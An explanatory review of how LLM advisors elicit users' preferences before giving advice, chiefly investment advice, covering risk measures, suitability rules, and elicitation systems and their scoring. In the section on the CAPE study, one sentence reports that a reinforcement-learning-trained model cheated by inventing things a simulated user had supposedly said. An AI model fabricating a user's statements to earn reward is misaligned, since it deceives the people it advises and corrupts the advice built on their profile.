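# Eliciting a user's preferences through conversation before an LLM gives advice: how often it succeeds and what happens when it fails

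## What it means to find out a person's preferences before advising them

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions and interpreting the answers. Financial planners and travel agents do it before they recommend anything. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, now do it too, because they often start with almost no information about the person they are advising on a fund, a holiday or a laptop.

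Suppose a woman with $30,000 in savings tells an LLM advisor that she would like to start investing. The advisor asks what the money is for. She says she would like some extra income and does not expect to touch the savings themselves for about ten years. When the advisor asks whether she would rather own large, established companies or younger ones that might grow faster, she picks the established ones. The advisor then asks how she would react if her investments lost a fifth of their value in a year, and she says she would hate it but would probably not sell. The advisor notes that she wants regular income, prefers established companies, dislikes large losses but can hold through one, and has a horizon of about ten years. She then asks about a small biotechnology firm that a colleague mentioned. The advisor replies that the firm pays no dividend and its share price swings widely, so it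 fits poorly with the preferences she described.

The conversation has an elicitation stage and an advice stage. In the first, the advisor records what it has inferred about the user in a preference profile, which it then uses in the second to give advice. Facts about a firm that support one recommendation for a cautious user could support the opposite recommendation for a user whose profile reads "comfortable with losses, wants growth".

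Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, built a laboratory experiment on this division, using the small model Llama-3.1 8B. Their advisor asks about a list of preferences, such as industry and acceptable risk, and ends the elicitation stage when it judges that the answers cover the list. The median participant spent five minutes and eleven seconds on this stage. An LLM then records what the person said about each preference, or notes that they said nothing relevant. For the personalised versions of the advisor, the researchers add this profile to the model's instructions as a few short sentences. The participant discusses each of four stocks in a separate conversation, then ranks them. An error can enter at any step, through a poor question, a confused answer, an inaccurate summary, or advice that ignores an accurate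 profile. It is hard to tell which occurred from the final recommendation alone.

### What the advisor has to find out

A client's goals are what the money is for, such as a house deposit or a pension. Tastes are preferences among ways to reach those goals. In an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, for example, one fictional investor likes healthcare companies and another looks for undervalued firms. Constraints, such as a tax position or a date by which the client needs cash, limit the choice whatever the client would like. The same categories apply to other kinds of advice. A traveller's goal might be to rest, their taste might be for small hotels, and their constraint might be that they cannot leave before Friday.

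The profile needs separate entries for risk tolerance, which is how much financial risk a person is willing to take, and risk capacity, which is how much loss their age, income, wealth and time horizon allow them to bear. *From Risk Preferences to Portfolios* (2025), a comparison of survey questions about risk, makes the same distinction using definitions from the investment profession. Capacity is an investor's "objective ability" to take on risk, and appetite, which the study treats as another word for tolerance, is the amount of risk one is willing to take "in pursuit of reward".

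A person can be willing to take a financial risk that they can't afford. For example, a 61-year-old man stops work next month with $80,000 in savings, and he needs $20,000 a year until his pension starts in four years. He has traded shares for decades, enjoys it, and says truthfully that he would take substantial risks for substantial returns. An advisor that goes by this answer might put 90% of his money in stocks. If stocks then fall by 40% and stay down, he loses 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of his savings. The remaining $51,200 lasts a little over two and a half years, so he runs out of money about 17 months before his pension starts, even though the loss itself may not upset him.

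His capacity for risk has to set the limit, because willingness to take risk can't replace the missing money. A young saver with a secure job, decades until retirement and no wish to take any risk is a harder case. Her caution could be a settled preference that an advisor should respect, or it could come from unfamiliarity that ten minutes of explanation would change.

*Investment Risk Profiling*, a guide from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, recommends that advisors separately assess a client's ability to take risk, tolerance of losses and "risk need" (roughly, the risk that the client's goals would require) before reconciling them in a portfolio. Practice seems to fall short of this. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, from CFA Institute Research Foundation, complains that the industry labours over "spuriously precise" measurements of tolerance and neglects capacity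 to take risk, which in many cases matters more. It also criticises advisors who start from the return a client "requires", which is slightly at odds with the guide's inclusion of risk need.

Capacity for risk depends mostly on facts a client can look up, such as an account balance or a retirement date. Tolerance for risk isn't recorded anywhere, so researchers have devised several instruments to measure it.

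### Ways of asking about risk

The simplest way to find out a person's preferences is to ask a single question with four possible answers. The Survey of Consumer Finances, which the US Federal Reserve runs every three years, has asked one about financial risk since 1983. Respondents choose the statement closest to the risk they are willing to take when they save or invest: "substantial financial risks expecting to earn substantial returns", above-average risks for above-average returns, average risks for average returns, or no financial risks. In *National Distribution of Investment Risk Tolerance*, Yao and Hanna calculated from the 2001 survey that 4.5% of Americans chose substantial risks, 18.2% above-average, 37.4% average and 39.8% none.

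Almost anyone can answer such a question in seconds, but it is coarse. More than three-quarters of respondents choose the two lowest levels, and the steps between levels may not be equal. Each statement also pairs a level of risk with a level of return, so a person who doubts that extra risk brings extra return has no good option. Grable and Lytton (2001), in *Assessing the Concurrent Validity of the SCF Risk Tolerance Question*, compared the question with a 13-item questionnaire. They concluded that the question doesn't cover the full range of risk tolerance and might instead reflect people's attitudes to investment choices or their experience.

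In 2016, the Federal Reserve added a finer scale to its survey, a rating from 0 ("not at all willing" to take risks) to 10 ("very willing"). Using data from 2022, *From Risk Preferences to Portfolios* found that both scales work as measures of tolerance and that the longer one gives a more detailed picture of who owns risky and conservative assets. However, one person's 6 may be another's 4, and the same person often gives a different number some months later. Neither question measures capacity for risk, so the man of 61 could honestly answer 9 regardless of his capacity.

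Multi-item questionnaires measure attitude to risk with several kinds of question, for instance about a past loss, an imagined windfall and a choice of funds, and then add up the scores. One odd answer matters less among a dozen others. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and found multi-item measures considerably more reliable than single questions. But errors cancel only if they are independent, and a client who misunderstands the word "volatility" will misunderstand it in every item that uses it. Thirteen fixed questions are also a lot to answer in a chat.

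Economists often prefer to watch people choose between gambles. A researcher might offer someone $50 for certain or a coin toss for $120 or nothing. The toss is worth $60 on average, so a person who takes the $50 gives up $10 of expected value to avoid the risk. By varying the certain amount until the person switches, the researcher can measure their caution. Everyone faces the same task, and nobody has to describe themselves. Yet Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of such behavioural measures at only 0.25, against 0.61 for people's own ratings of their willingness to take risks. Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Possible reasons they suggest are that the tasks also measure skill with numbers, that the laboratory setting may outweigh individual tendencies, and that a stable estimate takes many trials.

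In the same analysis, the average correlation across categories of measure, such as self-ratings and gambles, was around 0.1 or lower. The measures seem to capture partly different things. Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, but differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. An advisor that replaces a rating with a lottery question may therefore record a different trait in the user's profile under the same heading.

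Open conversation is the most flexible way to elicit preferences, and LLMs have made it cheap. It can cover goals, tastes, constraints and capacity as well as tolerance. An advisor can explain a term, ask for a reason, return to two answers that conflict, or include a 0–10 rating or a gamble. But the answers are hard to compare, because two clients rarely get the same questions and there is no table of scores to place their answers against. The resulting profile therefore depends on how the advisor interprets them. Clients can also provide little information. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, elicitation averaged about 15 turns and participants wrote about ten words per turn, so a typical profile rested on fewer than two hundred words from the participant.

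### Why investment advice is the main test case

Much of the earlier research on conversational elicitation dealt with films, books, restaurants and travel. Takayanagi and colleagues argue that it assumed people can state their preferences when asked, and that this assumption fails in finance. Most people can say whether they like horror films, but an inexperienced investor choosing between bonds and ETFs (funds that trade on an exchange like shares) may have no meaningful answer to give. The advisor then has to teach and elicit preferences at once, and the two tasks interfere with each other. Explaining what a bond is just before asking whether the client wants any has some influence on the answer.

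Mistakes in investment advice are also more serious than mistakes in film recommendations, which waste an evening. Someone whose portfolio does not suit them can lose a large part of their savings.

Unlike film recommendation, finance has legal rules about what an advisor must know. Under the requirement called suitability, investment advice must fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. FINRA's *Suitability* sets out Rule 2111, which requires US brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. They must make diligent efforts to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may want cash) and risk tolerance. A newer rule, Regulation Best Interest, replaces Rule 2111 when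 brokers make recommendations to people investing for personal, family or household purposes. Its text, *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, repeats the same list of facts but sets a stricter standard, requiring the broker to act in the customer's best interest. *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*, by SEC staff, lists further items, including debts, marital status and financial goals.

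The American lists include risk tolerance, but capacity for loss has to be inferred from age, finances and time horizon. Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, covers both by requiring firms to obtain the information they need to recommend investments in line with the client's "risk tolerance and ability to bear losses". In the United Kingdom, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* makes these separate tests, so the man of 61 would pass the test of willingness to take risk but fail the test of ability to bear losses.

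These duties apply to brokers and investment firms, and whether they also apply to a general-purpose chat assistant is a separate legal question. Researchers still use them as a yardstick. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, point out that reasonable advisors will disagree about the right portfolio for a given client, so there is no single correct portfolio to check a recommendation against. They can still test whether it meets the suitability standard, under which a recommendation should reflect risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and liquidity needs together. An advisor that responds to only one of these has not met the standard.

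### Whose preferences the studies use

To score a profile, a researcher needs a set of reference preferences that the profile should match. Who plays the client determines where these preferences come from, which limits what a study can conclude.

Results from real people apply most directly to actual clients, but there is no record of their true preferences. Researchers can only compare the profile with what people say about themselves or what they later choose, and both are imperfect measures. Some studies use real people's data without any live conversation. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) took the recorded survey answers of 800 American households and asked seven LLMs to give advice based on them. This design can show how advice responds to real answers, but not how well an LLM would have obtained those answers by asking.

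Takayanagi and colleagues had each participant play one of three investors: a growth-oriented healthcare enthusiast, a conservative income seeker or a risk-taking value investor. Participants received a narrative of 150 to 200 words about their investor and had to infer three key preferences that it didn't list. This design gives the researchers known preferences to check the advisor's findings against, while keeping human phrasing and misunderstanding. It also lets many people present the same needs, so that a human expert and several versions of the LLM face comparable clients. However, a participant who misreads the narrative can make a competent advisor look bad, and participants don't risk their own savings. Three investors with three preferences each are also a narrow sample of what clients want.

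A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with hidden preferences and answers the advisor's questions. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations cheaply and change one feature at a time. Because they wrote the hidden preferences, they can calculate exactly how far a recommendation falls short of the best option. Simulation is therefore well suited to comparing questioning methods. It is weaker evidence about success with people, since a simulated user may know the vocabulary and answer consistently where a real client would hesitate or guess. A high score shows that a method can recover preferences from a user who has them ready to state, but Takayanagi and colleagues doubt that inexperienced investors have theirs ready.

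Some studies give an LLM written profiles of synthetic clients instead of having it talk to simulated users. Ross and Lo generated 1,000 such profiles, including age, income and risk tolerance, and asked the models for portfolios. The models didn't question the clients, so the results apply only to the advice stage.

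## Choosing the questions and deciding when to stop

An LLM advisor can ask almost anything, so it needs a way to choose the next question and to tell when it has asked enough. The simplest methods leave both decisions to the model's judgement. Before each turn, the most elaborate methods calculate how much each candidate question would probably reveal.

### Working through a checklist

The usual starting point is the loop that Takayanagi and colleagues gave their LLM advisor. The advisor has a list of preferences to fill in, and after each reply from the user it checks which are still missing. It asks another question if any are missing and stops once the list is complete.

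A checklist takes almost no work to build, and a compliance officer can compare it with the list of facts in FINRA's rule. Its weak point is the stopping test, which counts a topic as covered once the client has said something about it. Answering the question about risk with "medium, I suppose" counts as much as explaining how one held on to shares through the crash of 2008. The loop also gives every topic equal priority, so it can spend three turns asking about industries when the client needs the money back next spring and probably shouldn't own shares at all.

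### Letting the model ask freely

Without a list, the model has to work out what matters. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people. They instructed GPT-4 to read the conversation so far and ask something informative but easy to answer. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third made up examples for the person to accept or reject, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Each person spent five minutes explaining one of three things: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a website should accept as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted their verdicts on new cases.

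Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that. Questioning led to better predictions in six of ten comparisons, and did better in seven of ten on a score that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in all three tasks, although the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing. One person's paragraph shows why questions can help. It said that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but the same person accepted an address ending in .edu when shown one.

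GPT-4 was instructed to ask informative questions, but the method didn't measure whether they were informative. One remedy is more training. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model's questions allowed a more accurate reconstruction of the user's profile after it was fine-tuned on generated data. Another remedy is to choose the questions by calculation instead of leaving the choice to the LLM.

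### How a Bayesian method picks a question

A Bayesian method represents the advisor's uncertainty about what the user wants as probabilities. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each set of preferences the user might have. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a user with a given set of preferences would give each possible answer. When an answer arrives, the method multiplies the prior probability of each set of preferences by the likelihood of that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one. These updated probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next question.

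To choose that question, the method asks how much uncertainty each candidate would remove. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and zero is certainty. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty that it is predicted to bring:

Expected gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer, weighting each answer by its probability.

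Suppose a client is equally likely to be cautious or growth-seeking. The advisor could ask, "Would you sell if your investments fell by a fifth?" If 80% of cautious clients and 20% of growth-seeking clients would say yes, then a yes makes it 80% likely that the client is cautious, and a no makes it 80% likely that they are growth-seeking. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of about 0.28 bits. The advisor could instead ask whether the client checks share prices every week. If 60% of one type and 40% of the other would say yes, either answer leaves a 60/40 split, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The gain is then only about 0.03 bits, about a tenth of the gain from the question about selling.

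Now suppose the client says yes, and the advisor has another question that separates the two types equally well. A second yes would raise the probability of "cautious" from 80% to 94%, and a no would return it to 50%. The expected gain is smaller this time, at 0.18 bits, because there is less left to learn. This suggests stopping once the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below some minimum. The right minimum depends on how much of a burden another question would be for the user.

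The arithmetic is accurate only if the likelihoods are. If clients misread the question about selling, so that the true split is 60/40, a single yes will leave the advisor 80% sure when it should be 60% sure, and it will stop asking too early. Information gain also doesn't measure whether an answer will affect the advice. A question that separates clients who want to invest in healthcare from those who prefer technology scores well even if the advisor can only offer three index funds.

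### Two early systems

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined this calculation with an LLM in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter in a domain and ranks them by importance. For news, one feature was whether an article discusses science. OPEN models a reader's interest in an article as a weighted sum of the article's features. Its prior allows a wide range of weights, and the range is widest for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.

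Each question asks the user to choose between two options with two features each, such as science and politics or sport and cookery. Ten features allow 990 such questions. OPEN selects the one with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into ordinary English. To model the user's answers, OPEN uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking an option rises with its lead in value over the other. The chance is 50% when the values are equal and 73% when the option leads by 1. Since the exact update is too hard to compute, OPEN approximates it with particles, each of which is a complete guess at the user's weights. After each answer, OPEN gives more influence to the guesses that made that answer likely.

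The researchers tested OPEN on real people, about 40 for each method. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN did best on a score that rewards early improvement in predicting those choices. Part of its advantage came from its questions, which led to better predictions than GPT-4's pairwise questions when OPEN made the predictions in both cases. Another part came from how it used the answers, since OPEN predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers.

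When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise questions from either source, but OPEN could not use them because its update only accepts a choice of A or B. One participant found the open-ended questioning repetitive, and another felt that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the features by importance, but those rankings predicted their choices poorly, which is a problem for any advisor that simply asks people what matters to them.

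*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PEBOL, a system that tracks each item in a catalogue separately instead of using a list of features. For each item, it keeps running totals of the evidence for and against, both starting at 1. If a user says yes to "patriotic themes", a small language model estimates how well each film's description fits that phrase. A war film that fits with probability 0.9 gets 0.9 added to its total for and 0.1 to its total against, so its estimated appeal rises from 0.5 to 1.9/3, or about 0.63. A romantic comedy with a fit of 0.1 falls to 0.37.

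PEBOL also differs in aiming to find the user's favourite item, so learning about items the user will never want is of little use. One of its selection rules, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from the belief distribution for each item and picks the item with the highest value. Another, upper confidence bound, picks the item with the highest optimistic estimate. Both favour items that look good or whose estimates are uncertain. GPT-3.5 then writes a yes-or-no question about some aspect of the chosen item.

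The tests used three catalogues, containing 100 restaurants, 100 films and 100 recipes. Each catalogue had 100 simulated users, and each user liked exactly one item. The system scored 1 for a user if it ranked that item first, 0.5 if second, and so on, with 0 if the item fell outside the top ten. The average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank, and random guessing would get about 0.03. After ten questions, PEBOL reached 0.27 on restaurants, against 0.17 for the best plain LLM, Gemini Pro. Its lead was smaller on films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16).

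Much of PEBOL's success there may come from giving the LLM a list of aspects it has already asked about, rather than from PEBOL's beliefs. When Austin and colleagues removed the list, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16, roughly the level of the plain LLM. In one of their sample dialogues, plain GPT-3.5 followed a positive answer with nearly the same question, then repeated that question word for word. A developer can prevent this repetition without Bayesian methods.

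### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to investment portfolios. It extends OPEN by taking its preference dimensions from real portfolio data, accepting several kinds of answer, and starting from survey evidence about investors.

Each dimension is a weighted average of portfolio features. "Risk tolerance", for example, counts a portfolio's risk level, volatility and share of stocks negatively, and its share of bonds positively, so a high weight on this dimension means that the client prefers safety, despite its name. The value of a portfolio to a client is the sum of its scores on all dimensions, each multiplied by a weight for how much the client cares about that dimension. GUIDE holds 200 particles, each with its own set of these client weights and a share of the total probability. After every answer, it multiplies each particle's probability by the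 likelihood of that answer under the particle's weights.

If a few particles hold nearly all the probability, GUIDE replaces the whole set with new variations on those few and checks the variations against everything the client has said so far. Otherwise, one early answer could eliminate guesses that later answers would have supported.

GUIDE measures uncertainty over the ranking of portfolios rather than over the weights. This avoids much of the useless information, because a question scores zero if no answer could change the ranking. However, the ranking includes every portfolio, so a question that only settles the order near the bottom still scores above zero.

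The system has five ways of gathering evidence:

- **Comparing two portfolios.** The likelihood again follows the Bradley–Terry model. If portfolio A is worth 0.7 and B 0.5 under one particle's weights, such a client picks A 60% of the time. Against a particle with the values reversed, this is the 60/40 question of the earlier example, so a single comparison can be weak evidence.
- **Comparing two dimensions**, such as low fees against high income.
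- **Asking about rules.** "Nothing above 40% risk" is a limit, which a weighted sum can't properly express. GUIDE treats a hard rule as a filter that removes portfolios, and a soft rule as a penalty.
- **Reading free text.** An LLM scores a statement such as "I love volatility" on every dimension, and GUIDE converts the scores into a bounded update of the particles. OPEN had no equivalent of this.
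- **Proposing a new dimension** when the client mentions something that the existing ones miss. The proposal must correspond to measurable features of portfolios.

GUIDE begins each conversation with a discovery phase of at least two turns, in which it only works out which dimensions matter to the client. In the calibration phase that follows, it chooses between comparisons and rule questions, asking the one with the highest expected gain after some corrections. One correction lowers the estimated gain for question types that have recently failed to reduce uncertainty, and another makes GUIDE switch types if a single type dominates without result.

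The prior comes from the 2024 investor survey of the National Financial Capability Study, an American study of household finance. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average by at least ten points on a 100-point scale. For instance, if investors over 55 scored 12 points below the average on time horizon, and 80% of them fell below it, the program would write a rule that older investors have shorter horizons, with a confidence of 0.8. A developer can accept, edit or drop each rule. GUIDE applies the rules only after the discovery phase, so that population averages don't steer the first questions.

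GUIDE stops its regular questioning when its uncertainty about the ranking has been low and steady for several turns. Before recommending anything, it asks a few more comparison questions that are most likely to change which portfolio ranks first. If the top portfolio changes, GUIDE resumes its regular questioning.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on a catalogue of 75 portfolios with five investors simulated by Claude Sonnet 5: an aggressive young one, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one who cares about sustainability and one who wants global breadth. They ran each method in 50 conversations of 15 turns with each investor, and it recommended a portfolio after every turn. The score was regret, the value to the investor of the best portfolio minus the value of the one recommended. Regret is in units of the investor's hidden value function, so it doesn't translate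 into money. The average results follow, including those for two reduced versions of GUIDE that ask the client to compare portfolios but use neither rule questions nor comparisons of dimensions.

| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey prior or discovery | GUIDE, comparisons only, with both | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
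| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

For the first five turns, GUIDE does far better than both older systems. Its regret then rises again, more than doubling to 0.081 by turn 15, when the full system is no better than the version without survey prior or discovery. The version that discovers dimensions and then asks only for portfolio comparisons ends with a third of that regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late in the conversation, a type of question that GUIDE hasn't used for a while can look informative and then disturb a posterior that already fits well.

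They add that the stopping rule would end a real conversation once progress levels off. It may, but the rule can only track GUIDE's own uncertainty, because regret depends on weights that no advisor can see. A system can also become confident while its recommendations get worse. Every method ran for the full 15 turns, so the regret figures don't show whether the rule would have ended the conversation near turn 5, when stopping would have helped most.

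The survey prior had no measurable effect by itself. A fourth version, with the prior but without discovery, scored 0.444 at turn 1 and 0.237 at turn 5, practically the same as the version with neither. The large improvement appeared only when the researchers added discovery. They did not test discovery without the prior, so the prior may still contribute when combined with discovery.

GUIDE's advantage over plain LLMs was less clear than its advantage over OPEN and PEBOL. It reached its lowest regret sooner than GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 did for the young investor and the retiree, but Tiwari and colleagues describe it only as competitive for the other three. GUIDE's language steps ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so some of the gap between them in the table may come from the difference in models.

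A bigger reservation is that the investors' hidden value functions are weighted sums of portfolio features, the same form that GUIDE assumes, so GUIDE only had to find the weights. Real preferences may not take this form. The 61-year-old whose savings must last until his pension can tolerate extra risk up to a point, beyond which it is ruinous. GUIDE's hard rules could express such a limit, but only if a question reveals it. Tiwari and colleagues did not evaluate GUIDE with people and leave that to future work.

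Some human evidence fits the pattern in the table. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people eight scripted conversations and had them choose the reply they would prefer from the system. While the user's wishes were still vague, most chose questions about attributes, such as "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?" As the wishes became more concrete, more people chose a comparison of particular items, and by the later stages most did. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in every situation, and 25% thought item comparisons were. The study measured which questions people like and did not test how well they work. In GUIDE's experiment, though, the version that performed best over 15 turns explored dimensions first and then only compared portfolios.

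All these systems describe a person by scores on dimensions or items, but some wishes are hard to express that way. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and then adds that it must contain no dairy. The paper's method, GOOD, keeps a changing collection of goals in plain language. After each exchange, an LLM proposes new goals and removes those that no longer apply. The LLM then compares pairs of candidate goal sets to select the likelier one given the conversation, and GOOD converts the results into probabilities. The next question is about goals that remain uncertain. In tests with simulated users in shopping, household robotics and coding, Ma and colleagues report that GOOD matched users' intentions better than methods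 that don't track goals this way. However, nobody has calibrated the probabilities, which are based on an LLM's estimates of what is likely.

### Inferring what the advisor never asks

An advisor limited to five questions can't ask about fifteen preferences one by one. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, address this with CAPE, a system that learns in advance from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. If people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions, a new user's answer about tone can also help CAPE estimate their preference about definitions. GUIDE's survey rules adjust the starting point for groups of investors, whereas CAPE uses each answer to revise its estimate of every preference it hasn't asked about.

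Bose and colleagues studied preferences about how an assistant should explain things, using problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 50 simulated users for each problem. CAPE considered 15 possible preferences per problem, of which a user typically cared about two to four. It asked about five, and users gave a rating or said they had no strong preference. CAPE predicted the rest by linear regression. GPT-4.1 then wrote an explanation to suit the resulting profile and judged how well it matched the user's real preferences. On the final scale, an explanation written without any preference information scores 0, and one written with the user's complete true profile scores 100.

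CAPE averaged 80.8 across the four subjects. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 68.5 after reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that rewarded it for good final explanations. The same model averaged about 25 with only a prompt and a list of the preferences, a setup close to the checklist method. A fourth method asked no questions and assumed that each user had the population's average preferences. It scored 75.5, higher than the trained model. CAPE's five questions therefore raised the score by about five points compared with asking none.

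The choice of questions mattered even less. When CAPE picked its five questions at random but used the same inference method, the judge's score fell by 0.01 on a five-point scale in every subject. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per user. Nearly all of the benefit came from knowing how preferences correlate, which a developer can learn only from a large set of complete profiles.

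Relying on the population average would be rash for investments. It works well when most people want similar things, but it fails people who differ, such as the 61-year-old trader, whose age group's survey answers would suggest a caution he doesn't feel. Suitability rules also require a firm to try to learn the individual client's circumstances, and guessing from other people's answers hardly meets that requirement. It seems safer to use such guesses to choose what to ask, or as provisional entries that the client can correct.

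The simulated users in this study were deliberately terse and volunteered nothing. When Bose and colleagues tried more talkative ones, the model trained with reinforcement learning cheated by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these inventions, but a real client might have objected.

### Conversation or questionnaire

Investment firms already use fixed questionnaires to ask about preferences. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports a study in which real respondents took an interview with an AI, by text or voice, and then completed a standardised survey. They rated the interview as more motivating and engaging than the survey, and a large majority felt that it captured their individual views much better.

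The result is less encouraging for a chat-based advisor than it first appears. The preference for the survey was strongest among people who had typed their answers. Those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview, perhaps because people who volunteer to talk to an AI enjoy it more. The ratings also describe only the respondents' experience, so they don't show which format recorded their views more accurately.

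Evidence on whether adapting questions to earlier answers improves accuracy is indirect. In the study by Li and colleagues, one group rated randomly selected articles for the whole five minutes, which resembles a questionnaire that ignores earlier answers. GPT-4's open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions of what people wanted to read. The experiments with CAPE suggest a smaller benefit. On the mathematics problems, the model with reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions in the same order and still scored 76.2, against 80.1 for CAPE. CAPE also did almost as well with randomly chosen questions as with adaptive ones. A fixed set of questions may therefore work almost as well if the advisor interprets the answers well. Whether this holds for investors is unknown, because Tiwari and colleagues compared GUIDE with plain LLMs and older systems but not with the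 questionnaire that a firm would otherwise use.

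## Scoring the inferred preferences

Comparing a chat-based advisor with a questionnaire, or with another advisor, requires a score for the profile that each one produces. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, the profile had one entry for each of the three preferences behind the assigned narrative, and the researchers checked by hand how many it had captured. They averaged the results over everyone who had played the same investor with the same version of the advisor:

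Elicitation accuracy = (1/n) × Σ (reference preferences captured in a session ÷ number of reference preferences)

The sum runs over all n sessions, where n was ten for each combination of investor and advisor. If a profile of the conservative income seeker correctly includes the preferences for dividends and established companies but omits the third preference, that session scores 2/3.

Under this formula, a wrong entry lowers the score no more than a missing one, although it can do more harm. An advisor can still ask about a blank, but it will base its advice on a wrong entry. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses two measures, recall and precision, to distinguish the two cases. Recall is the share of the reference preferences that the profile captures, which for a single session is the same as elicitation accuracy. Precision is the share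 of the profile's entries that are correct. A profile with two correct entries and one blank has a recall of 67% and a precision of 100%. If the third entry is wrong instead of blank, recall stays the same but precision falls to 67%.

Takayanagi and colleagues also took the profile's headings from the reference preferences. Their score therefore measures whether the advisor got the right answer on a known topic, not whether it would have discovered that the topic mattered.

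### Thresholds and guessing

Suppose ten users have three preferences each, and an advisor captures two of the three for every user, for an accuracy of 67%. Its success rate is 100% if success means capturing more than half of a user's preferences, but 0% if it means capturing all of them. Another advisor might capture everything for six users and nothing for the other four, which gives it 60% on all three measures. It is slightly less accurate than the first advisor but does far better on the strictest measure.

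Researchers use both definitions of success. Takayanagi and colleagues counted a session as successful if the profile captured more than half of the preferences. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, required an answer that satisfied all of them. Each of their simulated users had a question and one to three hidden preferences. For example, a visitor to Mumbai might ask for restaurant tips without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. After every turn, the LLM under test wrote a complete answer, and another LLM judged whether it met the requirement. The conversation succeeded as soon as one answer passed, and failed if none had passed after ten turns.

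This test scores the answer instead of the profile, so a restaurant list that happens to include only mild food passes even if the advisor never asked about spice. An advisor can also learn everything about the user and still fail by ignoring what it learned. *PrefDisco* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring the discovered preferences and the final response separately. It also compares each response with one written without personalisation and one written with full knowledge of the preferences.

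Random guessing is the baseline for all these scores. With three yes/no preferences, there are eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses. All three guesses are right in one pattern, so a guesser passes the "all satisfied" test only 12.5% of the time. Exactly two are right in three more, so a guesser gets at least two right half the time. The guesser's accuracy is also 50%, the level Takayanagi and colleagues give for random answers. An accuracy of 67% is therefore only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It would be more impressive if one of the preferences were a choice among eleven industries, which is harder to guess.

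Chance can also have a large effect on a score from only ten sessions. They contain thirty preferences, and an advisor that guessed each one by tossing a coin would score between 33% and 67% about 95% of the time. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because an advisor that assumes everyone has the most common preferences can do much better without asking anything, as the population-average method did in the experiments with CAPE.

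### What the profile is compared with

When participants play an investor from an assigned narrative, their mistakes count against the advisor. If a participant confuses growth stocks with value stocks and the advisor accurately records what they said, the entry is scored as wrong. This method also doesn't show how unsettled real preferences can be, because the investor in the narrative has fixed preferences.

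Scoring against people's own questionnaire answers removes the role-play, but any error in those answers becomes an error in the reference. Ross and Lo call self-reported risk tolerance a noisy proxy for true risk preferences, and people can answer differently when asked again. If an advisor learned in conversation that a client had misread the questionnaire, it would lose points for inferring the client's actual preferences.

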